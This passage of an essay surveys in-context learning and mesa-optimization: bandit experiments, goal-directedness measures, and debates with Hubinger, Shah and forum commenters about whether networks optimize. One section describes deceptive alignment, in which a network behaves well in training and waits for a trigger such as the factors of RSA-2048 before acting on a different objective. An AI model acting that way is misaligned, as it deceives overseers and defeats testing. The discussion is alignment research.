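General-purpose language models have no such specialized training. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in text. The main problem had five buttons, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time. In more than 60% of runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average reward that a separate program had computed.

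Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the failures to those of the greedy rule. Suppose this rule tries each button once, and the best one happens to fail while another pays. The best button now has an average of 0, while the other's average will always stay above 0, so the rule never tries the best button again and never recovers from the disturbance of one unlucky press. This happens at least 34.8% of the time in the five-button problem (0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴)).

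These models are from 2023, and later researchers were more optimistic. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave language models a task along with all their earlier answers and a numerical reward for each. The tasks included arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. Answers improved as the context grew, and performance dropped without the rewards. Song and colleagues call this a "duck test", meaning that if the process looks like reinforcement learning in every respect, it probably is. But part of the resemblance comes from the prompts. In one version, the researchers alternately told the model to try something different and to build on its best answers, so they decided when it explored.

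*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the rewards matter by falsifying them. The researchers gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at programming and science tasks, with true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards. In all four conditions, the model did better than it did without any context, and the curves looked much the same. Even flipped rewards, which label the worst attempts as the best, lowered performance only slightly.

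They then tested six models on 60 programming problems each, with the same five attempts in the context whatever the rewards. True rewards beat both false rewards and no context in only 14 of the 360 cases. This low count is weaker evidence against the importance of rewards than it seems, because ties count against the rewards and must have been common. True rewards beat no context in 147 cases. If rewards made no difference and ties never occurred, true rewards would also beat false rewards in at least a third of those 147 by chance, but they did so in under a tenth.

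Their measurements of copying are more informative. Showing the model its worst attempt raised the rate at which it copied that attempt from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true, low reward brought the rate down only to 2.5%. For the best attempt, the rate rose from 1.1% to 1.8% without a reward and to 3.0% with it. Kwon and colleagues estimate from changes in log probability that reward has about 14% of the effect of seeing an attempt. But in the copying rates for the best attempt, the reward added 1.2 percentage points, while seeing the attempt added only 0.7. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context had the largest effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

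In the programming experiments, shuffling the lines of each attempt also barely changed the average score, which was 0.243, against 0.245 with the attempts intact. Replacing them with attempts at a different problem lowered it to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that these models mostly imitate what is in the context. That seems right for the models they tested, but they didn't test any with more than 100 billion parameters or any trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, so this may not hold for the largest current systems.

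### Trying hard and doing well

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

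In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it helps to measure each block several times. To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that makes the same measuring errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

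With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose one model measures badly and could average at most 16 cm. If it reaches that average, its goal-directedness is 1. A second model could average 16.9 cm but builds towers that average 16.4 cm. It gains 1.4 cm over a random pair out of a possible 1.9 cm, so its goal-directedness is about 0.74, even though its towers are taller.

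Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, generated text saying that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

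The method assumes that a model makes a full effort when it has only one block to measure. If it doesn't, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also point out that training may have given the models other objectives, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of these, but the score covers only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

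### Swapping the buttons

We can apply Flint's account to the learner and environment together by disturbing the environment, for example by swapping the two buttons halfway through an episode of 100 presses. A Bayesian learner that assumes the buttons never change has by then raised n to about 40, at 0.8 per press. After the swap, n falls at the same rate, so the learner needs about 50 more presses before it switches buttons, and by then the episode is over. It collects about 45 rewards before the swap and 5 after, no more than it would by flipping a coin to choose each press.

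A much simpler rule, which repeats the last button if it gave a reward and otherwise switches, does better. It gets about 81 rewards in the same episode because it returns to the better button almost immediately after the swap. Without the swap, it would get about 82, while the Bayesian learner would get nearly 90.

A trained network can also return to high reward after a change in the middle of its context, at least if its training included such changes. If the buttons have a 5% chance of swapping after each press, the ideal learner's confidence in a button that keeps paying levels off at about 94%. One failure lowers it to 64% and a second to 20%, so the learner switches after two failures in a row. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose payout rates changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network adapted faster in the fast-changing episodes and lost less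 reward than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate.

Recovery doesn't require learning here either. On the 9 × 9 grid, a program that always walks to the same square will recover from a push, but if we move the goal, only an agent that responds to reward will find it again.

Acting in an environment also removes a difference that seemed important for prediction. Within a forward pass, the gradient descender recovers from some changes to its activations, and the closed-form solver doesn't. When the learner acts, a wrong choice leads to poor results, which enter the context and correct later choices. A learner that computes n with an exact formula can therefore recover from a disturbance in the world, although nothing inside it would correct a value overwritten during the calculation.

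Everitt and colleagues ran a test much like the half-built house. A model stacks 15 blocks, but the tower collapses once it reaches a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores were more inclined to rebuild, except for the Gemini models. In another task, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, but the scoring method treats trouble with random actions as a limit on the model's ability. A model that recovers badly can therefore get a full score for goal-directedness and still be a weak optimizing system.

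### What the weights fix and what the context supplies

A learner trained like those of 2016 finds out from the context which button to press, but its weights make it respond to the number in the reward input. If we reported every payout as 0 and every failure as 1, a network trained on the two-button problem would settle on the worse button, because the reported results would look exactly as they do when the buttons are swapped. Its general goal of making this number high is fixed, but it gets its more specific goal, such as pressing left, from the context.

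Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between mesa-optimizers that have the base objective built in by training and those whose objective refers to information about the base objective in their input. The second kind can have a shorter description because the environment supplies some of the content, but its objective may refer to the wrong thing. In their example, an agent trained in mazes where all doors are red may learn to seek red objects instead of doors. Similarly, if a lamp lit up at every payout during training, a bandit learner might respond to the lamp instead of the payout, and we could find out only by lighting the lamp without a payout.

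Language models are usually given their goal as text, and the reward is only one part of that text. Kwon and colleagues prompted the model to solve a programming task and described the reward numbers as test success rates. A model that keeps writing sensible code when the numbers are false could be pursuing the stated task and ignoring bad information. However, this defense doesn't explain why shuffled code was as useful as intact code, and it doesn't treat the reward as a goal.

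*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent under controlled changes to its environment. The agent's behavior was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. The goal that best predicts a language model's behavior may therefore be a mixture of the task requested in the prompt and other content in the context.

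### An arm that pays in information

A reward-seeking description of a learner has to explain its behavior better than alternatives such as "it repeats whatever was rewarded last time". Wang and colleagues' 11-armed bandit is a good test. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. Arm 11 gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm gives 5. Each episode has five presses. On average, pressing arm 11 first and then the arm it reveals earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, trying the first ten arms one by one until the good one turns up earns 11, and sticking with the first arm tried earns 7.

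The trained network pressed arm 11 first, even though that arm yields an average reward of 0.55 and any other arm averages 1.4. We would predict this choice if we assumed that the network wants the most reward over five presses, but not if we assumed that it wants the highest immediate reward. Label prediction can't provide this kind of evidence for a goal, because the learner has no reason to give a worse answer now in order to learn more.

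But once we know the solution, the rule "press arm 11, then the arm it indicates" predicts the same choices as reward-seeking and is just as short. To distinguish them, we could force the network to press four ordinary arms that pay 1 and let it choose only the last press. Information is useless on the last press, so a reward-seeker should try one of the six remaining ordinary arms, which pay 1.67 on average, while a rule-follower would press arm 11.

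The final press can also distinguish an imitator from a reward-seeker. UCB chooses the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. In the version Duan and colleagues used, the bonus after t presses is c√(2 ln t / T), where T is the number of times the arm has been pressed and c is adjustable. Suppose c is 1 and, after 100 presses, arm A has paid 49 times out of 70 and arm B 18 times out of 30. The sums are 1.06 for A and 1.15 for B, so UCB presses B. That makes sense if many presses remain, but if only one is left, a reward-seeker presses A, which has paid 70% of the time against 60% for B. A transformer that faithfully imitates UCB would still press B, giving up expected reward to reproduce UCB's learning curve.

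### Bits in the world

Yudkowsky's measure ranks a predictor's own outputs, but for an agent it can rank the results of its actions, such as the number of payouts or the height of a tower. If the default is random pressing, which pays half the time in the two-button problem, 85 payouts in 100 presses score 42 bits. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is also easier to use on an agent, because an agent can influence more than its own output.

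We still have to choose a default, and the score depends on that choice. Picking the tallest pair from four blocks scores 2.6 bits if the default is a random pair. The same tower scores more if the default is a series of random commands, since many of those build nothing. For Kwon and colleagues' models, comparison with a default that has no context attributes the improvement to the earlier attempts. Comparison with a default that keeps the attempts but gives them random rewards attributes almost no bits to the rewards themselves.

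Bits also don't measure effort. The second tower builder in the earlier example would score more bits than the first because its towers are taller, although it is less goal-directed by Everitt and colleagues' measure. On the 50-armed bandit, Duan and colleagues' imitator of the Gittins index would likewise score more bits than the network they trained for reward, because the imitator got more reward.

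The accounts disagree most clearly about the transformer that imitates learning histories. It scores many bits for reward, and together with its environment it moves towards high reward from a broad range of starting points, so it can count as an optimizing system. Whether it counts as wanting reward under the intentional stance depends on cases like the last press, where "it wants reward" and "it does what UCB would do" predict different actions. It could still pass the mechanistic test. UCB computes a score for every arm and picks the highest, so a network that reproduced this calculation internally would be comparing possible outputs by an explicit criterion. Its mesa-objective, acquired by imitation, would then be UCB's score rather than reward.

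## Can behavior alone settle whether an in-context learner optimizes?

A transformer that imitates the bandit algorithm UCB and one that seeks reward may press the same buttons until the last press, when their choices differ. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, used cases like this to argue for defining optimization by what happens inside a system. He mentioned Dennett's intentional stance and Flint's account as alternatives. He objects that a behavioral definition doesn't help with two questions he cares about, how a trained network will act in new situations and how likely training is to produce an optimizer, though he doesn't think such a definition is necessarily wrong.

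### The end of the maze and the green arrow

Suppose we train a network to reach the end of small mazes, and a green arrow always marks the end. We then put it in larger mazes, with the arrow at a random place in the middle. The network might get lost, which would mean its skill didn't carry over. If it doesn't get lost, it might go to the end of the maze or to the arrow. We couldn't have predicted which from its behavior in training, because both goals led to the same place.

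Hubinger calls this a problem of unidentifiability. He thinks it also arises in distinguishing networks that search for ways to achieve an objective from networks that have only "a bunch of heuristics", and he expects the two kinds to generalize very differently. He guesses that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics. Because training had selected heuristics that win, its play had the obvious objective of winning, whether or not anything inside the system represented that objective.

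Unidentifiability also makes the outcome of training harder to predict. If several networks would score equally well, the score can't determine which one training will produce. That depends on the inductive biases of the training process, its tendency to favor some networks, such as simpler ones, over others with the same score. Hubinger argues that we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate whether these biases favor optimizers. He expects them to favor search to some extent, because a short search procedure can replace a very complex set of rules.

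Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that training mostly selects on behavior and that researchers can say little about networks' internals. He concluded that it might be easier to predict the behavior that training produces than the algorithm. Hubinger accepted both observations but replied that the rival networks all behave the same way in training.

### Which inputs tell the algorithms apart?

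In the running example, the query x = 1 corresponds to the small mazes and the query x = 3 to the large ones. The table below also shows what happens when the 3 moves from the query into the context. The gradient descender in the table has ten layers and a step size of ½. Two of the other learners are Bayesian. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 is equivalent to averaging over the normal prior used earlier, and the list averager assumes that w is either 1 or 4.

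| Learner | Context (1, 2), query 1 | Context (1, 2), query 3 | Context (3, 6), query 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descender | 1.998 | 5.994 | About −550,000 |
| Closed-form solver | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Ridge regression | 1.60 | 4.80 | 1.95 |
| List averager | 1.55 | 4.64 | 1.00 |
| Copier | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Lookup table | 2 | No entry | No entry |

The query x = 3 distinguishes the copier from the closed-form solver, just as the large maze distinguishes the two goals, but it barely distinguishes the gradient descender from the closed-form solver. The context (3, 6) does distinguish those two, because the gradient descender's step size is too large for that example and its error grows with every layer. An unfamiliar input is therefore informative only if the rival algorithms give different outputs for it, and finding such an input usually requires a guess about how they work. For instance, a researcher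 who didn't suspect a fixed step size would have little reason to test a large example input.

In this table, the closed-form solver generalizes best although it does no search, and the gradient descender, which is more plausibly searching, gives the worst answer. This runs against Hubinger's claim that search generalizes well. It also illustrates why Hubinger and colleagues doubted that search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The closed-form solver consistently minimizes squared error without searching, and the gradient descender can increase squared error even while using it to guide a search. However, a linear rule is an easy case because a formula gives the best answer. Most mazes and games have no such formula, and search may well be the best way to handle new situations in them.

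### What trained transformers match

Garg and colleagues made the same comparison with a real network, their transformer that came close to least squares on new linear rules. They also tested it with too few examples to determine the rule. In two dimensions, for instance, one example with the input (1, 0) and the label 2 fixes the first weight but not the second, which minimum-norm least squares sets to 0. Garg and colleagues measured how the transformer's prediction responded to small changes in the query. The prediction was most sensitive to changes in almost exactly the direction that least squares would give, whatever the number of examples. This rules out learners that fill in the missing weight some other way, but not gradient descent starting from zero, which also leaves the second weight at 0 because every step is a multiple of the input (1, 0).

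They also scaled the query. The error barely increased when they made it up to twice as large or up to 16 times smaller, and accuracy declined slowly beyond that range. An exact gradient descender, closed-form solver or Bayesian averager computes a rule from the context and multiplies it by the query, so doubling the query doubles the answer at any scale. The decline shows that the network isn't exactly any of these, but it doesn't favor one over another.

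In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with ridge regression and gradient descent. They found that the best match depends on the number of layers and the amount of noise in the labels, and that wide and deep networks approach the ideal Bayesian predictor. Shallow and deep transformers may therefore use different algorithms.

In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued for a faster algorithm, an iterative form of Newton's method. It improves an estimate u of 1/Σx² by repeating u ← u(2 − uΣx²). With the context (1, 2) and a start of u = ½, the implied w = uΣxy goes 1, 1.5, 1.875, 1.992. The gradient descender reaches these values after 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers. Each Newton step doubles the number of gradient steps needed to get the same result.

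We therefore can't tell from a final answer of 1.875 whether it came from two Newton steps or four gradient steps. Fu and colleagues instead compared the predictions at successive layers. They found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, while matching each further layer took exponentially more gradient steps. This is a good argument against plain gradient descent, but it isn't purely behavioral, because it uses predictions from inside the network.

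They also reported that transformers cope with data on which gradient descent struggles, where the examples vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one gradient step removes all the error in one direction but only 1% in another. A 12-layer network that takes one step per layer would still have 89% of the error in the second direction. If a 12-layer network answers accurately anyway, its outputs and layer count are enough to reject plain gradient descent. Dennett's argument against giant lookup tables also combines what a system does with a limit on its size. But accurate answers wouldn't rule out a variant like GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps.

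In all of these comparisons, researchers choose the best match from a list they wrote in advance. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer on rules in which only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero. It did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, a method that favors rules with few nonzero weights. Another transformer learned decision trees from as few as 100 examples. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The standard tree-learning algorithms that Garg and colleagues tried were not competitive with this transformer. Its outputs can show that it is better than those algorithms, but they can't identify the algorithm it uses if nobody has a candidate that performs as well.

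In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions at once to test how far this flexibility goes. The networks could identify the family from the context and learn the function almost as well as possible. On functions outside these families, they failed in various ways, even when the extrapolation was simple. A real learning algorithm can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the gradient descender does with the context (3, 6), so these failures alone don't show that the networks use heuristics instead.

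### Same outputs, different circuits

Gibson and colleagues compared outputs and also studied the circuits that produce them. They defined four ideal predictors for their Markov chains, two that memorize the training chains and two that generalize to new ones. In each pair, one predictor uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses which states follow which. The researchers measured how far the network's predicted probabilities were from each predictor's, using sequences from both the training chains and new ones.

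The new chains were essential because a network can do well on familiar chains by either memorizing or generalizing. But with many training chains, a network's outputs could still resemble those of both a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, because both predictors gave every state nearly equal probability.

They also found two mechanisms that lead to the same generalizing predictor. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. An induction head uses the tokens that followed each earlier A, which are B, C and B, so it gives B a probability of 2/3. Another circuit could first count every neighboring pair in the sequence (A to B twice, A to C once, B to A twice, C to A once) and then use the counts for pairs that start with A, which would also give B a probability of 2/3. In their exact form, the two methods make the same predictions on every possible sequence, so no input could distinguish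 them.

Gibson and colleagues showed that transformers can learn the second method. They forced the second attention layer to weigh all positions equally, which makes an induction head impossible. The network still learned to generalize, provided its vectors were long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities between the ten states. To recognize a circuit that works from a summary, they took networks that had memorized their training chains and replaced the internal summary of a sequence from one chain with that of a sequence from another. The networks then predicted according to the second chain.

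Gibson and colleagues' work on training supports Hubinger's claim that forecasting requires knowledge of internals. With about 94 training chains, networks with the same architecture and task distribution formed an induction head from some random starting points but never from others. Gibson and colleagues explained this as a race between the circuit that memorizes and the circuit that generalizes. Slowing only the induction head's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalization to win. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised that number about tenfold. Someone who knew only that both circuits fit the training data would have had no reason to predict either change.

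But the property they forecast, whether a network does well on new chains, is behavioral. Knowing how a virus works helps a doctor predict a fever, but the doctor still defines a fever by temperature. Similarly, we may need to study circuits to predict whether training will produce a network that optimizes, whichever definition of "optimizes" we use.

### How much behavior counts?

Hubinger's maze example shows that behavior in training doesn't determine the network's goal. But going to the arrow in a large maze is also behavior, and someone who knew what the network would do in every possible maze could tell the two goals apart without looking inside it. Dennett's standard isn't limited to a training set either. He asks whether a system is reliably and voluminously predictable. So part of the dispute is about how wide a range of behavior counts.

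Behavior on all possible inputs can distinguish any two networks except those that always behave the same, like the exact versions of the two Markov-chain circuits. A mechanistic definition may still classify such networks differently, but they generalize identically, and Hubinger says "it's the generalization behavior that we care about". Unidentifiability is therefore a strong argument for using internal evidence to predict behavior that nobody has seen yet, but a much weaker one for making the internals part of the definition.

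In practice, nobody can observe a network's behavior on every input. Hubinger points out that continued training doesn't solve this problem, because the network has to respond to each new input before training can correct that response. Correction may come too late if the response does irreversible harm.

He also describes a case in which testing would fail even with enormous effort. In what he calls deceptive alignment, a network with the wrong objective behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective. Such a network would need a sign that training is over. In an example Hubinger credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the sign is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time of the interview. The network could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but testers couldn't produce the pair to see how the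 network would react. Hubinger says the example isn't necessarily realistic.

We can build the same trap into a harmless learner. Suppose a network behaves like the closed-form solver unless two inputs in its context multiply to RSA-2048, in which case it copies a label. By the widest behavioral standard, it isn't a closed-form solver, because it would act differently in some contexts. No feasible set of tests would reveal this, but someone who understood the weights might find the check. Hubinger suggests looking for internal activations that would lead to failure, which may be easier than finding an input that produces them.

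Internal evidence can mislead too. Filan imagines a badly written maze program with a variable named "my_utility" for the length of the path and another named "my_maximizer" that minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path, though its variable names suggest the longest. Hubinger answers that the program's objective is the negative of the one named, and that tools that revealed the names but not the implementation would mislead us. The layered gradient construction is slightly misleading in the same way, since its query slot holds the prediction with the sign reversed. Someone who read that slot but missed the sign flip at the output would think the network was moving away from the right answer.

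The mechanistic definition is also hard to apply in practice, as Hubinger admits. Asked how often the networks we train are mesa-optimizers, he said he had no idea, but guessed that most are not. He said researchers couldn't yet look inside networks well enough to know whether they were searching. Gibson and colleagues show that this is now possible for two-layer transformers on a simple task, but understanding a large language model in the same detail is far harder.

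### Are people mesa-optimizers?

In a 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argues that the mechanistic definition is too strict. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced human brains that pursue other objectives. By this analogy, humans should be clear examples of mesa-optimizers. But Barnett thinks people do very little explicit optimization. In the discussion below the post, he suggests that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, relies mostly on heuristics, and hasn't been shown to compare the alternatives by an explicit objective. If so, humans don't meet the definition, although they can certainly be dangerous.

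For his other example, he imagines a small feed-forward network trained in a simulated world of chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good way to get reward in training, so the network learns to do that. It can follow a rule such as "if you see a key, move towards it, and otherwise follow the wall", which requires no search. If keys stop being useful, it will still collect them. Barnett prefers to talk about "malign generalization", which happens when a system trained on one objective does something so bad in deployment that we would prefer it to fail completely.

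On AXRP, Hubinger maintained that humans are mesa-optimizers of a kind, though he conceded that they are "relatively non-central" examples. Searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation, but people do sometimes compare strategies, and they may use search to choose the heuristics they then follow without thinking. This seems a reasonable reply to the claim that humans don't search. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they lack an explicit objective, since Hubinger also says he can't state what the human objective is.

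One of Barnett's commenters makes a similar point with three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escaping, Carol would leave only if she found an open door, and Bob lives like Carol but spends an hour a day planning his escape. A prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make all five fail at once. For someone who designs prisons, Bob is therefore much more like Alice than like Carol, even though he spends only about 4% of his day explicitly planning. On this view, the important question is whether we can explain a significant part of a system's behavior, not necessarily all of it, as optimization for the wrong goal.

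Rohin Shah, who earlier objected that coherence doesn't imply goals, replies that the argument for risk doesn't need the mechanistic definition at all. He would define the objective by the intentional stance and say that a system's capabilities might generalize when its objective doesn't. He distinguishes three levels of concern:

- a system might generalize badly in any way whatsoever;
- it might generalize in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal other than the one it was trained on;
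- it might contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function.

Shah worries most about the middle case and thinks readers of the 2019 paper tend to worry about the last. Which case people worry about affects which solutions they try. If every dangerous system had an explicit objective, we could try to find it in the weights and check it, but Shah doubts this would work for a system like Bob.

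One co-author of the 2019 paper largely agreed. He was willing to drop the claim that agents are optimizers, as long as people still distinguished a system's own goals from the criterion that training used to select it. That distinction makes sense even under the intentional stance. But he added that there is more to goals than the stance captures, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals.

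Shah's proposal lets us describe how an in-context learner fails without deciding whether its layers search or whether an error signal counts as an explicit objective. For example, the transformers that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained on sequences applied least squares to spurious pairs when given ordinary regression problems. Their ability to fit pairs had carried over to the new task, but the objective they appeared to pursue was no longer appropriate.

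However, the proposal doesn't solve the unidentifiability problem. Until the network is tested in the large maze, "wants the arrow" and "wants the end" predict its behavior equally well, so we can't use the intentional stance to choose between them. Shah's definition identifies the failure we should worry about, but we may still need to look inside the network to predict it. Barnett relies on internals when he argues that the key-collecting network is a set of heuristics that only looks like an optimizer from outside. A strict follower of Dennett would reply that "it wants keys" remains a good description as long as it predicts well.

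### Where does search end?

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, another forum post, argues that the word "search" is too ambiguous to separate dangerous systems from safe ones. It arranges strategies on a continuum from brute-force search over a large space to lookup tables. The strategies in between are, in order, search with heuristics; iterative methods such as Newton's, which exploit the structure of the problem; calculus, which finds a solution directly but still computes something; and simpler rules such as decision trees.

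The four in-context learners fit on this continuum fairly well. The gradient descender belongs with the iterative methods, the closed-form solver with calculus, the copier near the simple rules, and the lookup table at the end. The post proposes not to draw a line anywhere on the continuum. A system that searches and one that doesn't are equally concerning if they are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective. The post calls any system that effectively steers towards an objective a "mesa-controller", whether or not it searches.

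It reports an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that this definition includes every highly competent policy. In response, it adds the condition that the system not be completely "myopic", though it doesn't settle on a definition of the word. A system that only answers the current question as well as it can doesn't steer the world in any direction. All four regression learners work this way, so the condition would exclude them however they compute their answers.

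The post also argues for a mechanistic criterion based on explicit values instead of search. If a system has learned many separate habits and one turns out to be harmful in a new situation, we have little reason to expect the others to be harmful in the same direction. If the system instead derives all its behavior from one represented goal, a mistake in that goal will affect everything it does. Checking for such a goal seems a better reason to examine a system's internals than checking for search. The closed-form solver does no search, but its formula applies the same objective to every context, so if that objective is wrong for a task, the answers will be wrong in a predictable way.

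### Does it matter that a network minimizes squared error?

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in 2022 that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". In the comments on the LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, readers disagreed about whether this was important for AI risk. Davidad considered it the headline result. One critic replied that most worries about optimizers, such as power-seeking, depend on what they optimize. Most of those worries don't apply to an optimizer whose objective doesn't involve the real-world consequences of its outputs, such as a network that minimizes (x² − 2)².

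Another participant defended the wording, arguing that the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to care about consequences in the world or to seek power. If it did, the training algorithm that produces the network wouldn't be an optimizer either. The critic accepted this but repeated that most functions are safe to optimize.

A third commenter explained how the result could inform an argument about risk. One reason to doubt that mesa-optimizers will appear is that an internal optimization algorithm might be too inefficient, or too unlikely to be favored by training. A network that has learned such an algorithm is evidence against this. But training might still favor optimizers that only fit data over ones that try to change the world, and the result isn't evidence against that. This is the most balanced assessment in the discussion, but it assumes that the networks run an optimization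 algorithm, which is doubtful for a single layer.

Nostalgebraist objected that the network couldn't switch to another loss function, and also questioned whether the result explains in-context learning in language models. If a language model has to infer the objective from its context, a circuit with squared error built in can't be the whole explanation. A defender asked whether it would be enough if a prompt, or a single internal parameter, could switch a circuit between three loss functions. He also asked how much of the circuit we could change before it became a new one, and suspected there might be no clear cutoff.

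The readers knew exactly what the one-layer network computes and how its outputs compare with a gradient step. They agreed about both but still disagreed about whether the network was an optimizer in any sense that matters. Neither more behavioral tests nor a closer look at the weights would have settled that disagreement.
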